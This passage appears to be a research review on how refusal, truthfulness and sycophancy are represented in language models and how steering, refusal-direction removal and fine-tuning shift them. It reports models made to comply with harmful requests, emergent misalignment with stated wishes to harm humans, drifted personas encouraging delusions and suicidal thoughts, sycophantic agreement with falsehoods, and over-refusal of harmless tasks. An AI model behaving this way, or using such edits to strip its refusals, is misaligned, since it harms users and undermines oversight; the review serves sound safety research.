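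Both results could also be side effects of steering. Researchers choose a truth direction because it improves truthfulness and a refusal direction because it controls refusal, so steering with either may harm behavior they didn't select for. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that amplifying refusal features made a model harder to trick into harmful replies but worse at several benchmark tasks, even on safe prompts unrelated to refusal. If training leaves a model near a good balance, large pushes in most directions will make something worse. This plausibly explains the losses at −3 and beyond, but it is less convincing for removal of the refusal direction, which barely changed most knowledge scores.

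Fine-tuning results from *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* suggest that truthfulness and refusal can change in the same direction or in opposite directions. The fine-tuning data contained ordinary commonsense questions, either alone or mixed with harmful examples. In the table, "adapter" means fine-tuning only a small set of added weights, and TruthfulQA is the multiple-choice score based on the probabilities of all the true and false answers.

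| Fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B, AdvBench | Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | Qwen 2.5 7B, AdvBench | Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 52.8 | 0.2% | 63.0 |
| Standard, ordinary data | 9.2% | 52.5 | 0.2% | 63.6 |
| Adapter, ordinary data | 2.9% | 50.3 | 0.6% | 58.7 |
| Standard, mixed data | 86.0% | 52.6 | 26.0% | 63.9 |
| Adapter, mixed data | 55.2% | 51.9 | 14.0% | 52.1 |

The adapter models became less truthful and also refused less, with no sign of a trade-off. Standard fine-tuning on mixed data made Llama comply with 86% of harmful requests, but its truthfulness score fell by only 0.2 points. The same fine-tuning slightly raised Qwen's score, whereas the Qwen adapter model lost 10.9 points while complying with about half as many harmful requests. A single tight link between refusal and truthfulness, whether positive or negative, would not produce this pattern.

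## Do refusal, honesty and sycophancy depend on a common assistant persona?

Refusal and truthfulness could be loosely linked through the assistant persona. Developers train a chat model to play one character, a helpful and honest assistant, and refusing harmful requests may be as much a part of that character as telling the truth. If training or steering moves the model towards a different character, refusal, honesty and sycophancy could all change at once, even if their directions have little in common.

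There is good evidence that models represent characters, and that changing the character can change how a model responds to harmful requests. The evidence that sycophancy depends on the same character as refusal is weaker. In the most direct test so far, researchers cut sycophancy by more than half in one model, but the model's refusal of plainly worded harmful requests hardly changed.

### How one cause could move several behaviours

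Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the common-cause view in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pretraining, a model has to learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in a text to predict it well. Post-training then refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. Training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply, including in ways unrelated to the training example.

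A shared persona could affect both refusal and correction even if their directions don't overlap. Suppose an early layer contains a persona reading p, and later layers add 2p to a refusal reading and 3p to a reading for correcting the user. The refusal and correction directions are at right angles, so the cosine between them is zero. If p falls by 1, the refusal reading still falls by 2 and the correction reading by 3. But if a researcher removes the refusal direction in the later layer, the correction reading stays the same, because information doesn't flow back to the earlier layer.

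The common-cause view therefore explains some side effects more easily than others. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests could change the persona and so reduce truthfulness too. Projecting out the refusal direction wouldn't reduce truthfulness unless that direction overlaps with the persona, or later layers use the refusal signal for something besides refusing. So a common persona, even if strongly supported by evidence, would only partly explain the drop in TruthfulQA scores after this projection.

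### When one bad habit brings others

Much of the evidence for the common-cause view comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests and then expressed a desire to harm humans. Another model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Training a model on one trait seems to make it adopt the other traits of a character who would have that trait. People who sabotage code are more likely than others to be malicious, and people who use archaic bird names are more likely to live in the 19th century.

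The most convincing evidence is that changing the prompt can prevent the spread. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model learns from the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. The common-cause view predicts this, because writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest a malicious character. (A simpler possibility is that the model learns a narrower rule, to write insecure code when someone asks for it.)

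Researchers have also found features inside models that resemble characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and is also active on prompts that try to change the assistant's character to make it misbehave. Of the features examined, it was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. A follow-up from OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looks at features with the opposite effect.

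Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Training on misaligned examples strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and personas that evade safety training, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in normal models and lowered it to close to normal in misaligned ones. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

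Deception and safety features moved in opposite directions after the same training, as we would expect if they depended on a common persona. The steering results also show that the features affect behaviour and don't just change alongside it. But a misalignment rate doesn't separate refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy, so we can't tell from it whether a villainous persona also makes a model worse at rejecting popular myths.

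### The assistant axis

Villains are an extreme case. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much wider range of characters in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. They then computed a difference of means:

assistant axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation over other roles)

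In every model, the roles differed mainly along a line close to this axis, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant's end and bards and ghosts at the other. The axis doesn't come only from chat training, since pushing two base models towards the assistant's end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose.

A model's position on the axis partly predicts whether it will answer harmful requests. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. Across 2,750 such openings, distance from the assistant persona correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explains about 15–27% of the variation. The kind of character also matters, because a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, though the two roles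 are about equally far from the assistant.

Steering towards the assistant's end greatly reduced harmful answers to prompts that had asked for a harmful persona. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models more often gave harmless help instead. When asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, for example, Llama 3.3 70B suggested organising a boycott with steering, but included vandalism without it. A persona can therefore change how often a model complies harmfully without much change in how often it refuses, so measuring only one of these rates will miss part of the effect.

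Zhong and Li's measurements are consistent with this. The cosine between the assistant axis and the refusal direction was −0.12 in a Llama model and −0.06 in a Qwen model. Being more like the default assistant is therefore nearly unrelated to refusing, at least geometrically.

Long conversations can also move a model away from the assistant persona without anyone trying to misuse it. Coding and writing conversations kept models near that persona, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI caused them to drift. In case studies, models that had drifted reinforced users' delusions and supported their social isolation, and one encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. These failures combine sycophancy with harm, so a common cause is plausible, but users' requests also changed during the conversations.

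Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis has a causal effect by keeping two models' activations along it from falling below a normal level. This cut harmful answers to persona-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores for general knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following or emotional intelligence. Those benchmarks don't measure sycophancy or whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, so the experiment connects the assistant persona to harmlessness but not to truthfulness.

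### Where a compliant persona affects refusal

Zhong and Li tested more directly whether a persona can control refusal without sharing the refusal direction. They computed a compliant-persona direction by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant and under opposite instructions. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering along the persona direction reduced refusals sharply in Llama and less sharply in Qwen.

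They argue that the persona can't simply be cancelling the refusal signal, because the two directions would then have to be nearly opposite. This claim is too strong, because adding an amount m of the persona direction to Llama's activations lowers the refusal reading by 0.18m, which could be enough to stop a refusal if m is large. A better reason to doubt simple cancellation is that the overlap was larger in Qwen but the effect on refusal was larger in Llama.

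Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts in the model's late layers, after earlier layers have computed the refusal signal. Their first piece of evidence is that adding more of the refusal direction in late layers partly restored refusals, while adding it in an early layer did not. But they acknowledge that the early addition seems to have caused a separate failure. In Qwen, refusals became even rarer than with the persona alone.

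The paper's main evidence is that removing the persona direction after adding it brought Llama's refusal rate back to 97%, where it had started, while removing a random direction had no effect. However, the 97% figure comes from removing the persona direction at the layer where it was added, which just cancels the steering. Removing it at an earlier layer did nothing because it hadn't been added yet.

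Refusals recovered to 86% when Zhong and Li removed the persona direction two layers after adding it, but to only 50% when they waited four layers. So the persona's effect stays mostly along its own direction at first, then spreads to other parts of the activations. This supports the idea that a persona can influence refusal through later processing. It is weaker evidence about where that influence normally happens, because Zhong and Li chose where to add the persona.

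More than half of the steered Llama's replies were incoherent or complied only in part, so steering also didn't simply make the models obedient. It may put a model in a state that it would rarely reach by itself. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared prompting a model to adopt a personality with steering it towards the same one, and found that the two methods produced quite different activations, with cosines of only 0.11 to 0.20.

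It is also unclear whether Zhong and Li's direction represents a character. One of the requests they used to compute it asks for detailed information with no warnings or caveats, so the direction could instead represent a general readiness to comply. It is clearly not the default assistant persona, since its cosine with the assistant axis was only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

### Is sycophancy one trait?

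If a persona links refusal to sycophancy, it matters whether sycophancy is a single trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced a method that represents each trait, including sycophancy and hallucination, as a single vector. The vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on replies that show the trait on instruction and on replies that show its opposite. The paper also showed that training can shift a model along these vectors in unexpected ways.

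In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two models. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models rarely show by default, including sycophancy, hallucination and exaggeration. It had little effect on most traits that were already strong, such as empathy and being goal-oriented. Two uncommon traits can therefore both respond strongly to steering because the model has room to show more of each, even if they have no common cause.

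Zeng and colleagues also steered one model along two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs of uncommon traits, both traits became weaker than when steered separately. This never happened when either trait was a default one. If uncommon traits generally came from one alternative persona, we would expect them to reinforce each other. But each vector was already applied at the maximum strength tested, so the combination may have been too strong for the model.

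The geometry doesn't suggest a single persona direction either. In *Persona Non Grata*, the vectors for five broad personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B. Some pairs could still be strongly related, since positive and negative cosines cancel in an average.

Different sycophantic behaviours have different directions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and flattering praise. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by the 25th layer (0.07). The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Early layers thus seem to represent agreement in general, while later layers seem to represent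 whether the user is wrong.

The steering results are similar. Steering the same model towards agreement with false claims changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by only 1.0. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

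A general "sycophancy" vector averaged over several behaviours overlaps with the direction for each, so it can make a model both more agreeable and more flattering even if the two have no common cause. Similarly, a persona vector that changes both sycophancy and refusal may not show that they have a common cause. If the examples used to compute it included harmful compliance, it would probably affect refusal for that reason alone.

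*Sycophantic Praise* (2026), by some of the same researchers, groups praise with subtler ways of affirming people, such as accepting how they frame a problem, as expressions of one tendency to flatter. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which separates praise from agreement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that agreement itself has several causes. Two models could get the same sycophancy score yet need different remedies if one seeks approval and the other avoids conflict.

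There may be no simple direction that controls whether a model gives in when a user repeatedly pushes back. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction in either model it tested.

Other results support a broader cause. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for ordinary roles changed sycophancy about as effectively as vectors built to change it. The paper also cites earlier work in which a persona's agreeableness correlated with sycophancy at up to 0.87. Giving a model a different role can evidently change how often it agrees with people, whether or not all forms of sycophancy share a direction.

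### Sycophancy, lying and the decision to correct someone

In the available evidence, sycophancy is more closely connected to truthfulness than to refusal. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* compared the attention heads most involved in sycophancy with those most involved in telling true statements from false ones. In twelve open models, 40–87% of the heads in one group were also in the other, with a median of 67%.

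Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model contradict a user but are not essential for judging facts. This is another case where a model becomes more willing to go along with a falsehood without losing the ability to recognise it. (Ying and colleagues' failure to detect sycophantic lies with ordinary truth probes is compatible with this, because shared heads can write different directions.)

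For matters of opinion, where there is no factual error to detect, models used many of the same heads as for false claims, but a nearly perpendicular direction. So the shared heads don't show that agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with an opinion are the same process.

Post-training can reduce sycophancy while leaving this machinery largely in place. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with users' false beliefs 39% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training, did so only 3.5% of the time, yet the share of heads common to sycophancy and lying fell only from 79% to 71%. The newer post-training could have selected a more candid persona, or it could have just taught the model not to agree with users' false beliefs.

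Those experiments did not include refusal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied both refusal and sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 7B in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, and found that refusal was much easier to describe with one direction than sycophancy was. When they disrupted the connections that produce the refusal reading and then restored only that reading, 94% of the lost refusal signal returned.

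For sycophancy, the comparison was between the model instructed to be sycophantic and the same model instructed not to be. Changing the sycophantic version's value along the persona vector to match the other version's removed only 30% of the difference in preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything else in that layer's activations removed 49%, and replacing all of them removed 81%. Most of what made the model sycophantic was therefore outside the persona vector, even though steering along the vector strongly affected sycophancy.

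The 94% and 30% figures aren't directly comparable. In the refusal test, the researchers repaired damage to connections they chose for their effect on the refusal reading, so a large recovery was likely. The sycophancy test compared two states that the model can reach through instructions. Still, the 30% result is a reason not to treat a persona vector as the whole persona.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu mapped connections for both sycophancy and refusal but did not report how many the two shared. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues made one of the few attempts to measure this overlap, and found that overlap between behaviours in general did not reliably predict whether changing one would affect another.

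### Does less sycophancy mean more refusal?

The clearest test is to change a model's sycophancy and see whether its refusal changes too. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) did this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* with three Qwen3.5 base models of different sizes. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that most distinguished sycophantic replies from independent ones, then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones.

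In some runs, the sycophancy feature was artificially added throughout training and removed afterwards. This left the models less sycophantic than ordinary training did, because with the feature already active, they could fit the sycophantic answers with smaller changes to their weights. Adding the opposite of the feature left the models more sycophantic than ordinary training did.

This gave Wang and colleagues models that had seen the same examples but learned different amounts of sycophancy. In the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, supplying the feature lowered the share of sycophantic answers from roughly 86% under ordinary fine-tuning to roughly 33%, a drop of 53.5 percentage points. Its refusal rate on 296 harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points, or about five requests. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal fell by 7.1 points. Making the models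 more sycophantic didn't consistently weaken refusal either.

Random features sometimes raised refusal at least as much as the sycophancy feature did, so even the small increase in the largest model may be unrelated to sycophancy.

The result is more striking because Wang and colleagues chose the feature using examples from seven kinds of situation, including bad plans, false premises and harmful requests. A feature that distinguished sycophantic from independent answers in these examples might also have represented harmful compliance, which should have made a link with refusal easier to find.

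The same harmful requests gave a different result when the user ended each one with a short appeal, such as praise or disappointment, that pressured the model to comply. The table shows changes in the refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Model | After ordinary sycophancy training, compared with the base model | With the feature supplied, compared with ordinary sycophancy training |
|---|---|---|
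| Qwen3.5 2B | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −25.3 | +14.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −27.7 | +26.4 |

In the largest model, sycophancy training lowered refusal under pressure from roughly 92% to 64%, and supplying the feature prevented about 95% of that loss. Without pressure, the model supplied with the feature refused only about 5 percentage points more of the requests. Sycophancy and refusal therefore seem to be connected, but mainly when refusing would disappoint someone who has openly asked for approval or trust.

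There are two reasons for caution about the recovery. First, Wang and colleagues chose which trained versions to test partly for their low sycophancy, and they describe some of the training recipes as exploratory. Second, the appeals flattered the model or played on its sympathy, but they also told it to comply, so a model that had become more obedient but no more eager to please would probably also do worse on this test.

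The experiment also started from base models, before post-training had established a full assistant character. In a finished chat model, sycophancy and refusal might be more closely connected, or refusal might be better protected. Both possibilities would be fairly easy to test with the same method.

### Persona, habits or readiness to comply?

Three things could explain why these behaviours sometimes change together. A model may have one persona with many traits. It may have learned several separate habits from the same post-training data, in which the preferred answers tend to be honest, harmless and candid at once. Or it may have a general readiness to do what users want, which makes it comply with harmful requests and agree with false claims.

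| Experiment | One persona | Separate habits | Readiness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model on sycophantic answers | Refusal falls if sycophantic characters usually also help with harm | Refusal falls mainly on requests that resemble the training examples | Refusal falls with or without pressure |
| Train a model to write insecure code that nobody requested | Other malicious behaviour appears | Little changes outside code | Little changes, since no user wanted insecure code |
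| Move a model away from its usual assistant role | Several behaviours change, depending on the new role | Behaviours change separately | Little changes unless the new role is more obedient |

Emergent misalignment favours the persona explanation. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can express a desire to harm humans. That desire is hard to describe as compliance, and it has too little in common with insecure code to be the same narrow habit. The difference between angel and demon characters also fits, because a model's behaviour depends on which character it plays as well as on how far it has moved from the assistant.

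Wang and colleagues' results fit separate habits better than a general readiness to comply. Their sycophantic training examples showed models giving in to people who wanted approval, and refusal weakened most on requests that included a similar appeal. A general readiness to comply should have weakened refusal of plainly worded requests too, and reducing it should have made those refusals more common. A narrower tendency to obey when someone insists remains plausible.

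The persona explanation can also fit these results, since a flattering character might still refuse to help with a crime. But this flexibility is a weakness, because the explanation could also have fit a sharp fall in refusal, on the grounds that flatterers are weak-willed and do whatever people ask. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their model explains what assistants do. To test it fairly, researchers would have to predict, before training, which traits go together, perhaps by measuring how often they occur together among characters in pretraining text. They would then check whether training on one trait changes the others to a matching degree.

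Readiness to comply also doesn't fully explain truthfulness. It could explain why a model accepts a user's false premise, but not why a model with weaker refusal would choose a popular falsehood when the user has expressed no opinion. The broader readiness to assert things explains that case better, though it has no obvious connection with flattery.

Refusal, honesty and sycophancy most likely depend partly on a common persona and partly on more specific mechanisms. Fine-tuning on bad behaviour can shift a model's whole character, while smaller changes to sycophancy affect refusal mainly when the two conflict over what the user wants. Projecting out a refusal direction differs from both because it doesn't teach the model anything new. To check whether it also disturbs the persona, one could record a model's position on the assistant axis while it answers TruthfulQA questions, before and after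 the projection. If the model moved most on the questions it newly got wrong, a change of persona would be a plausible cause. If its position didn't change, the loss of truthfulness would need a more specific explanation.

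## How can one safety property be edited without damaging another?

Editing refusal along a direction at right angles to the truth direction is guaranteed to preserve the truth reading only in the layer where the edit happens. Suppose an activation has a truth reading of 2 and a refusal reading of 4, and a later layer adds half of the refusal reading to the truth reading, raising it to 4. Removing the refusal direction in the earlier layer leaves the truth reading there at 2, but the later layer then has nothing to add, so the truth reading stays at 2 instead of rising to 4.

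Wollschläger and colleagues showed this kind of influence in real models, though between two refusal directions at right angles to each other rather than between refusal and truth. On 128 harmful instructions, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Let x be the activation in a normal run, y the activation at the same point when a researcher removes direction b throughout the model, and z the activation when the researcher removes direction a. The two directions are representationally independent if, in every layer considered,

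cos(x, a) = cos(y, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(z, b)

Two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the other as strongly present as before. Testing this requires running the model on particular prompts, whereas orthogonality can be calculated from the directions alone.

Wollschläger and colleagues penalised changes in these cosines during their search and found pairs of directions that come close to this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, the two directions barely affected each other. But the researchers measured independence only at the last token of harmful instructions, so the same directions might still interact when the model answers a question about a popular myth. No published study seems to have looked for a refusal direction that is representationally independent of a truth direction.

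For truthfulness, they tested a different constraint, searching for a refusal direction whose removal would change the model's replies to harmless instructions as little as possible. Removing this direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 3.1 points across seven models, compared with 5.6 points for the usual direction. The per-model reductions in this loss averaged 40%, ranging from 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B to 61% in Qwen 2.5 14B. The constraint therefore helped, but more than half of the loss remained on average, perhaps because the average change in replies to harmless instructions can miss a loss of truthfulness.

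### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

To stop fine-tuning on ordinary data from weakening refusal, *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* proposes a repair that keeps the training updates away from features that support refusal:

1. Find the attention heads that support refusals and the heads that support wrong answers, and keep those on both lists.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on attention outputs, so that the mixed activity of these heads separates into features.
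3. Score each feature's influence on the model's refusals of about 200 harmful prompts, and on wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. Discard features that matter for both and keep those specific to refusal.
4. Treat the remaining features as directions. All the combinations of these directions form the refusal subspace.
5. At each training step, compute the gradient, which tells the training program how to change the weights to reduce errors on the training data. Subtract the part of the gradient that lies in the refusal subspace, and train with the rest.

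If g is the gradient and Π(g) is its projection onto the refusal subspace, the update uses

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Projecting a refusal direction out of a model's activations weakens refusal. This method applies the same operation to the training updates instead, which stops training from changing refusal.

For example, in two dimensions, suppose the refusal subspace is the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is g = (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the projection of g onto u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this remainder with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the update no longer moves along u. The remainder is less than half as long as g (1 compared with 2.24), and its second component has changed sign. Protecting refusal this way can therefore slow learning and even reverse the change to a particular weight.

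The guarantee is weaker in practice. The features are directions in the activations but the gradient is over weights, and the formula doesn't specify how to convert between them. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales the update to each weight separately. On the first step it makes all entries about equal in size, so (0.8, −0.6) becomes a multiple of (1, −1), whose dot product with u is −0.2. If the rescaling comes after the projection, part of the update moves back into the refusal subspace. Even an update with no component in the subspace can affect refusal through later layers.

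The results are still good. The table compares Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning, after ordinary LoRA (the adapter training in the earlier comparison) and after LoRA with the projection. MC1 is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model assigns the highest probability to the one true answer.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, AdvBench | 0.77% | 2.88% | 0.58% |
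| Harmful compliance, StrongReject | 0.32% | 0.96% | 0.00% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 36.5 |
| Average accuracy on seven other tasks | 67.2% | 76.4% | 75.1% |

On AdvBench, these percentages correspond to about 4, 15 and 3 unsafe replies. The projection prevented most of the damage that ordinary LoRA caused, but it didn't make the model noticeably safer than it was before training. The MC1 gain over the original model is about 14 questions out of 817, which could be due to chance.

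Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results. Its MC1 score fell from 47.3 to 43.8 under ordinary LoRA but rose to 49.3 with the projection. The benefit was much larger when a tenth of the training data was harmful. Llama then complied with 4.0% of AdvBench requests with the projection and 55.2% without it. Its MC1 score was also higher after this mixed training (37.8) than after training on ordinary data alone, which the paper's theory doesn't explain.

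The comparison with ordinary LoRA is not entirely fair, because the repair used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary LoRA did not. A control suggests these prompts aren't the main reason for the gain in safety. When Mahmoud and colleagues protected 100 random features per layer in the same training procedure, Llama complied with 3.1% of AdvBench requests after ordinary training and 40.0% after mixed training. If that control used the extra prompts too, the choice of features must account for most of the improvement. But they don't report TruthfulQA scores for random features, so restricting the updates in almost any way could produce the same gain in truthfulness.

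The repair also has drawbacks. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be impractical at scale because the sparse autoencoder needed a billion tokens of training text. Average accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with ordinary LoRA in Llama and 2.1 points lower in Qwen, although both models did slightly better on the task they were trained for. They also report a gain of about 19 points over standard fine-tuning, but they miscalculated the average of the seven standard fine-tuning scores. It is 68.7%, not 56.2%, so the real gain is 6.4 points.

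Mahmoud and colleagues tested the repair on commonsense training, but not on the truthfulness steering that had made Llama comply with three quarters of AdvBench prompts. It is therefore unknown whether the same protection would allow a large gain in truthfulness without loss of refusal.

Trying the training stages in a different order is a much easier precaution. Son and colleagues trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. Models given safety training first refused harmful requests reliably but lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy. Starting with knowledge training preserved both, and the models still learned the two kinds of refusal.

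### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

Chat models also refuse some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. Reducing over-refusal is a legitimate reason to weaken refusal, and strengthening refusal can make it much worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B to 5.46%, but also made the model refuse 75.96% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

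To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on three models to separate 100 harmful prompts from 100 everyday instructions, then tested them on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The probes classified these lookalikes much as they did the harmful prompts. But the training data contained no harmless prompts about sensitive topics, so the probes may have learned to detect the topic rather than the harm. Zhang and colleagues also translated Llama's activations into words, layer by layer. For the lookalikes, the words included both "sure" and "unfortunately", which suggests that the model represents reasons to answer as well as reasons to refuse.

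Zhang and colleagues propose two changes to safety training. One adjusts the weight of each harmful example according to how closely it resembles harmless examples that look harmful. The other places refusals after the beginning of a harmful reply, so that the model learns to refuse based on more context than a few alarming words. They report a better balance between safety and over-refusal than earlier defences.

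Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary tasks that contain alarming text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". The prompts that the model wrongly refused were close in activation space to prompts that it answered for the same task. The direction from answered to refused prompts also varied with the task, and its average cosine similarity with the general refusal direction was only about 0.41 at one of the middle layers.

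Maskey and colleagues therefore compared removing the general refusal direction with a treatment fitted to each task.

| Requests refused | Before | General direction removed | Task-specific treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Removing the general direction reduced over-refusal by 30 points and correct refusal by 45. The task-specific treatment reduced over-refusal by 55 points, to zero, and correct refusal by 35. That is a better result, but losing more than half of the correct refusals would be unacceptable in a public assistant. Maskey and colleagues recommend such treatments only where developers are confident that the task is harmless. The evidence is also limited, since all 48 wrongly refused prompts in the main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis.

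The two accounts of over-refusal are compatible if the model represents a direct question about a sensitive topic as harmful but still represents a translation task containing the same words as translation. A fix developed on one kind of harmless request that resembles a harmful one may then fail on the other.

A more selective option, so far only proposed, would be to edit only the parts of a refusal that depend on its type. In Son and colleagues' models, the parts specific to missing knowledge and to safety separate mainly in the last few layers. An edit there might reduce unnecessary safety refusals while leaving admissions of ignorance intact. But if the model commits to refusing before it represents the reason, as Son and colleagues suggest, a late edit could change the stated reason without changing the refusal.

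Another difficulty is that the signal relevant to over-refusal seems to be spread across many components in late layers. Maskey and colleagues took the output of one attention head on a prompt the model answered and substituted it into a prompt the model wrongly refused. The most influential heads, all in late layers, reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals, while steering a whole late layer reduced over-refusal from 55% to about 18%. A useful late edit would also have to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

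### Reducing hallucination and dishonesty selectively

Conditional steering applies an edit only when a prompt's activation is similar enough to the activations of the prompts the edit is meant for. Suppose steering against hallucination causes an extra unsafe reply on 10% of prompts, and the condition limits steering to 5% of all prompts. If the risk is the same for every prompt, extra unsafe replies fall from 10 to 0.5 per hundred prompts. But the entanglement remains, so the risk is still 10% on the prompts that are steered.

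In Siu and colleagues' experiments, gated steering was usually the most effective way to reduce hallucination, and it added only small side effects compared with steering under a strict limit on output changes. It worked less well against demographic bias. They suggest that the gate opened too often because bias questions resemble the everyday instructions used to calibrate it.

Their data don't fit this explanation very well. They report how accurately each gate separated target prompts from everyday ones as an F1 score, which accounts for both missed prompts and false alarms (1 is perfect). The scores average about 0.90 for implicit bias and 0.83 for invented facts. The problem is more likely that the gate learned to exclude only everyday instructions. It could still open for other multiple-choice questions, a format that many of the side-effect tests use.

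Gated steering also partly weakened Llama's refusal of harmful requests in the earlier case of supplied texts. A better gate wouldn't help there if the harmful requests resemble the target prompts.

The effect of an edit also depends on how its strength is spread across layers. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered seven models towards honesty and tested them on MASK, the benchmark of honesty under pressure. Steering a single layer lowered the honesty scores of two Qwen models, from 27.0 to 24.4 and from 23.4 to 20.9. Spreading the steering over many layers, with the most in the middle, instead raised their scores to 33.9 and 30.1.

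In Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the total strength fixed and changed only its distribution.

| Distribution of steering in Llama 3.1 8B | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 20.8 |
| Concentrated in a band around the best single layer | 11.9 |
| Equal in every layer | 24.3 |
| Random across layers | 27.6 |
| Smooth curve with its peak in the middle | 38.0 |

Góral and colleagues tuned the curve's shape on a quarter of the benchmark and reported results on all of it, which gave the curve an advantage. They varied only the distribution, not the direction, so the experiment can't show how much a random direction would have changed honesty. But a range from 11.9 to 38.0 is large enough to suggest that a poor choice of layers can make a useful edit harmful. They didn't measure refusal, so it isn't known whether spreading the steering also spreads its side effects.

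### What benchmarks of side effects have found

Entanglement, as Siu and colleagues measure it, counts improvements and losses alike. They therefore also divide it into a harmful and a beneficial part:

entanglement² = harm² + benefit²

The table gives a selection of their results in percentage points, combined across three models and five steering methods.

| Steering goal | Behaviour affected | Entanglement | Harm | Benefit |
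|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | Social behaviours, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Less refusal | Moral judgement | 9.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Less refusal | Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Less hallucination | Refusal | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Less hallucination | Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Less hallucination | Moral judgement | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Less bias | Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

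Harmful changes make up 84% of the total squared entanglement. Benefits outweigh harms only for epistemic integrity after refusal is weakened. Siu and colleagues measure epistemic integrity by combining TruthfulQA with a test of whether a model subtly alters an opinion when asked to rephrase it. A model that refuses less may rephrase provocative opinions more faithfully, and this gain could offset the consistent fall in TruthfulQA scores.

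Steering against hallucination changed refusal by only 0.8 points, so a severe trade-off is not inevitable. But many of these edits also did little to reduce hallucination, especially invented facts in the Gemma and Qwen models, so refusal may have changed little because the edits were weak.
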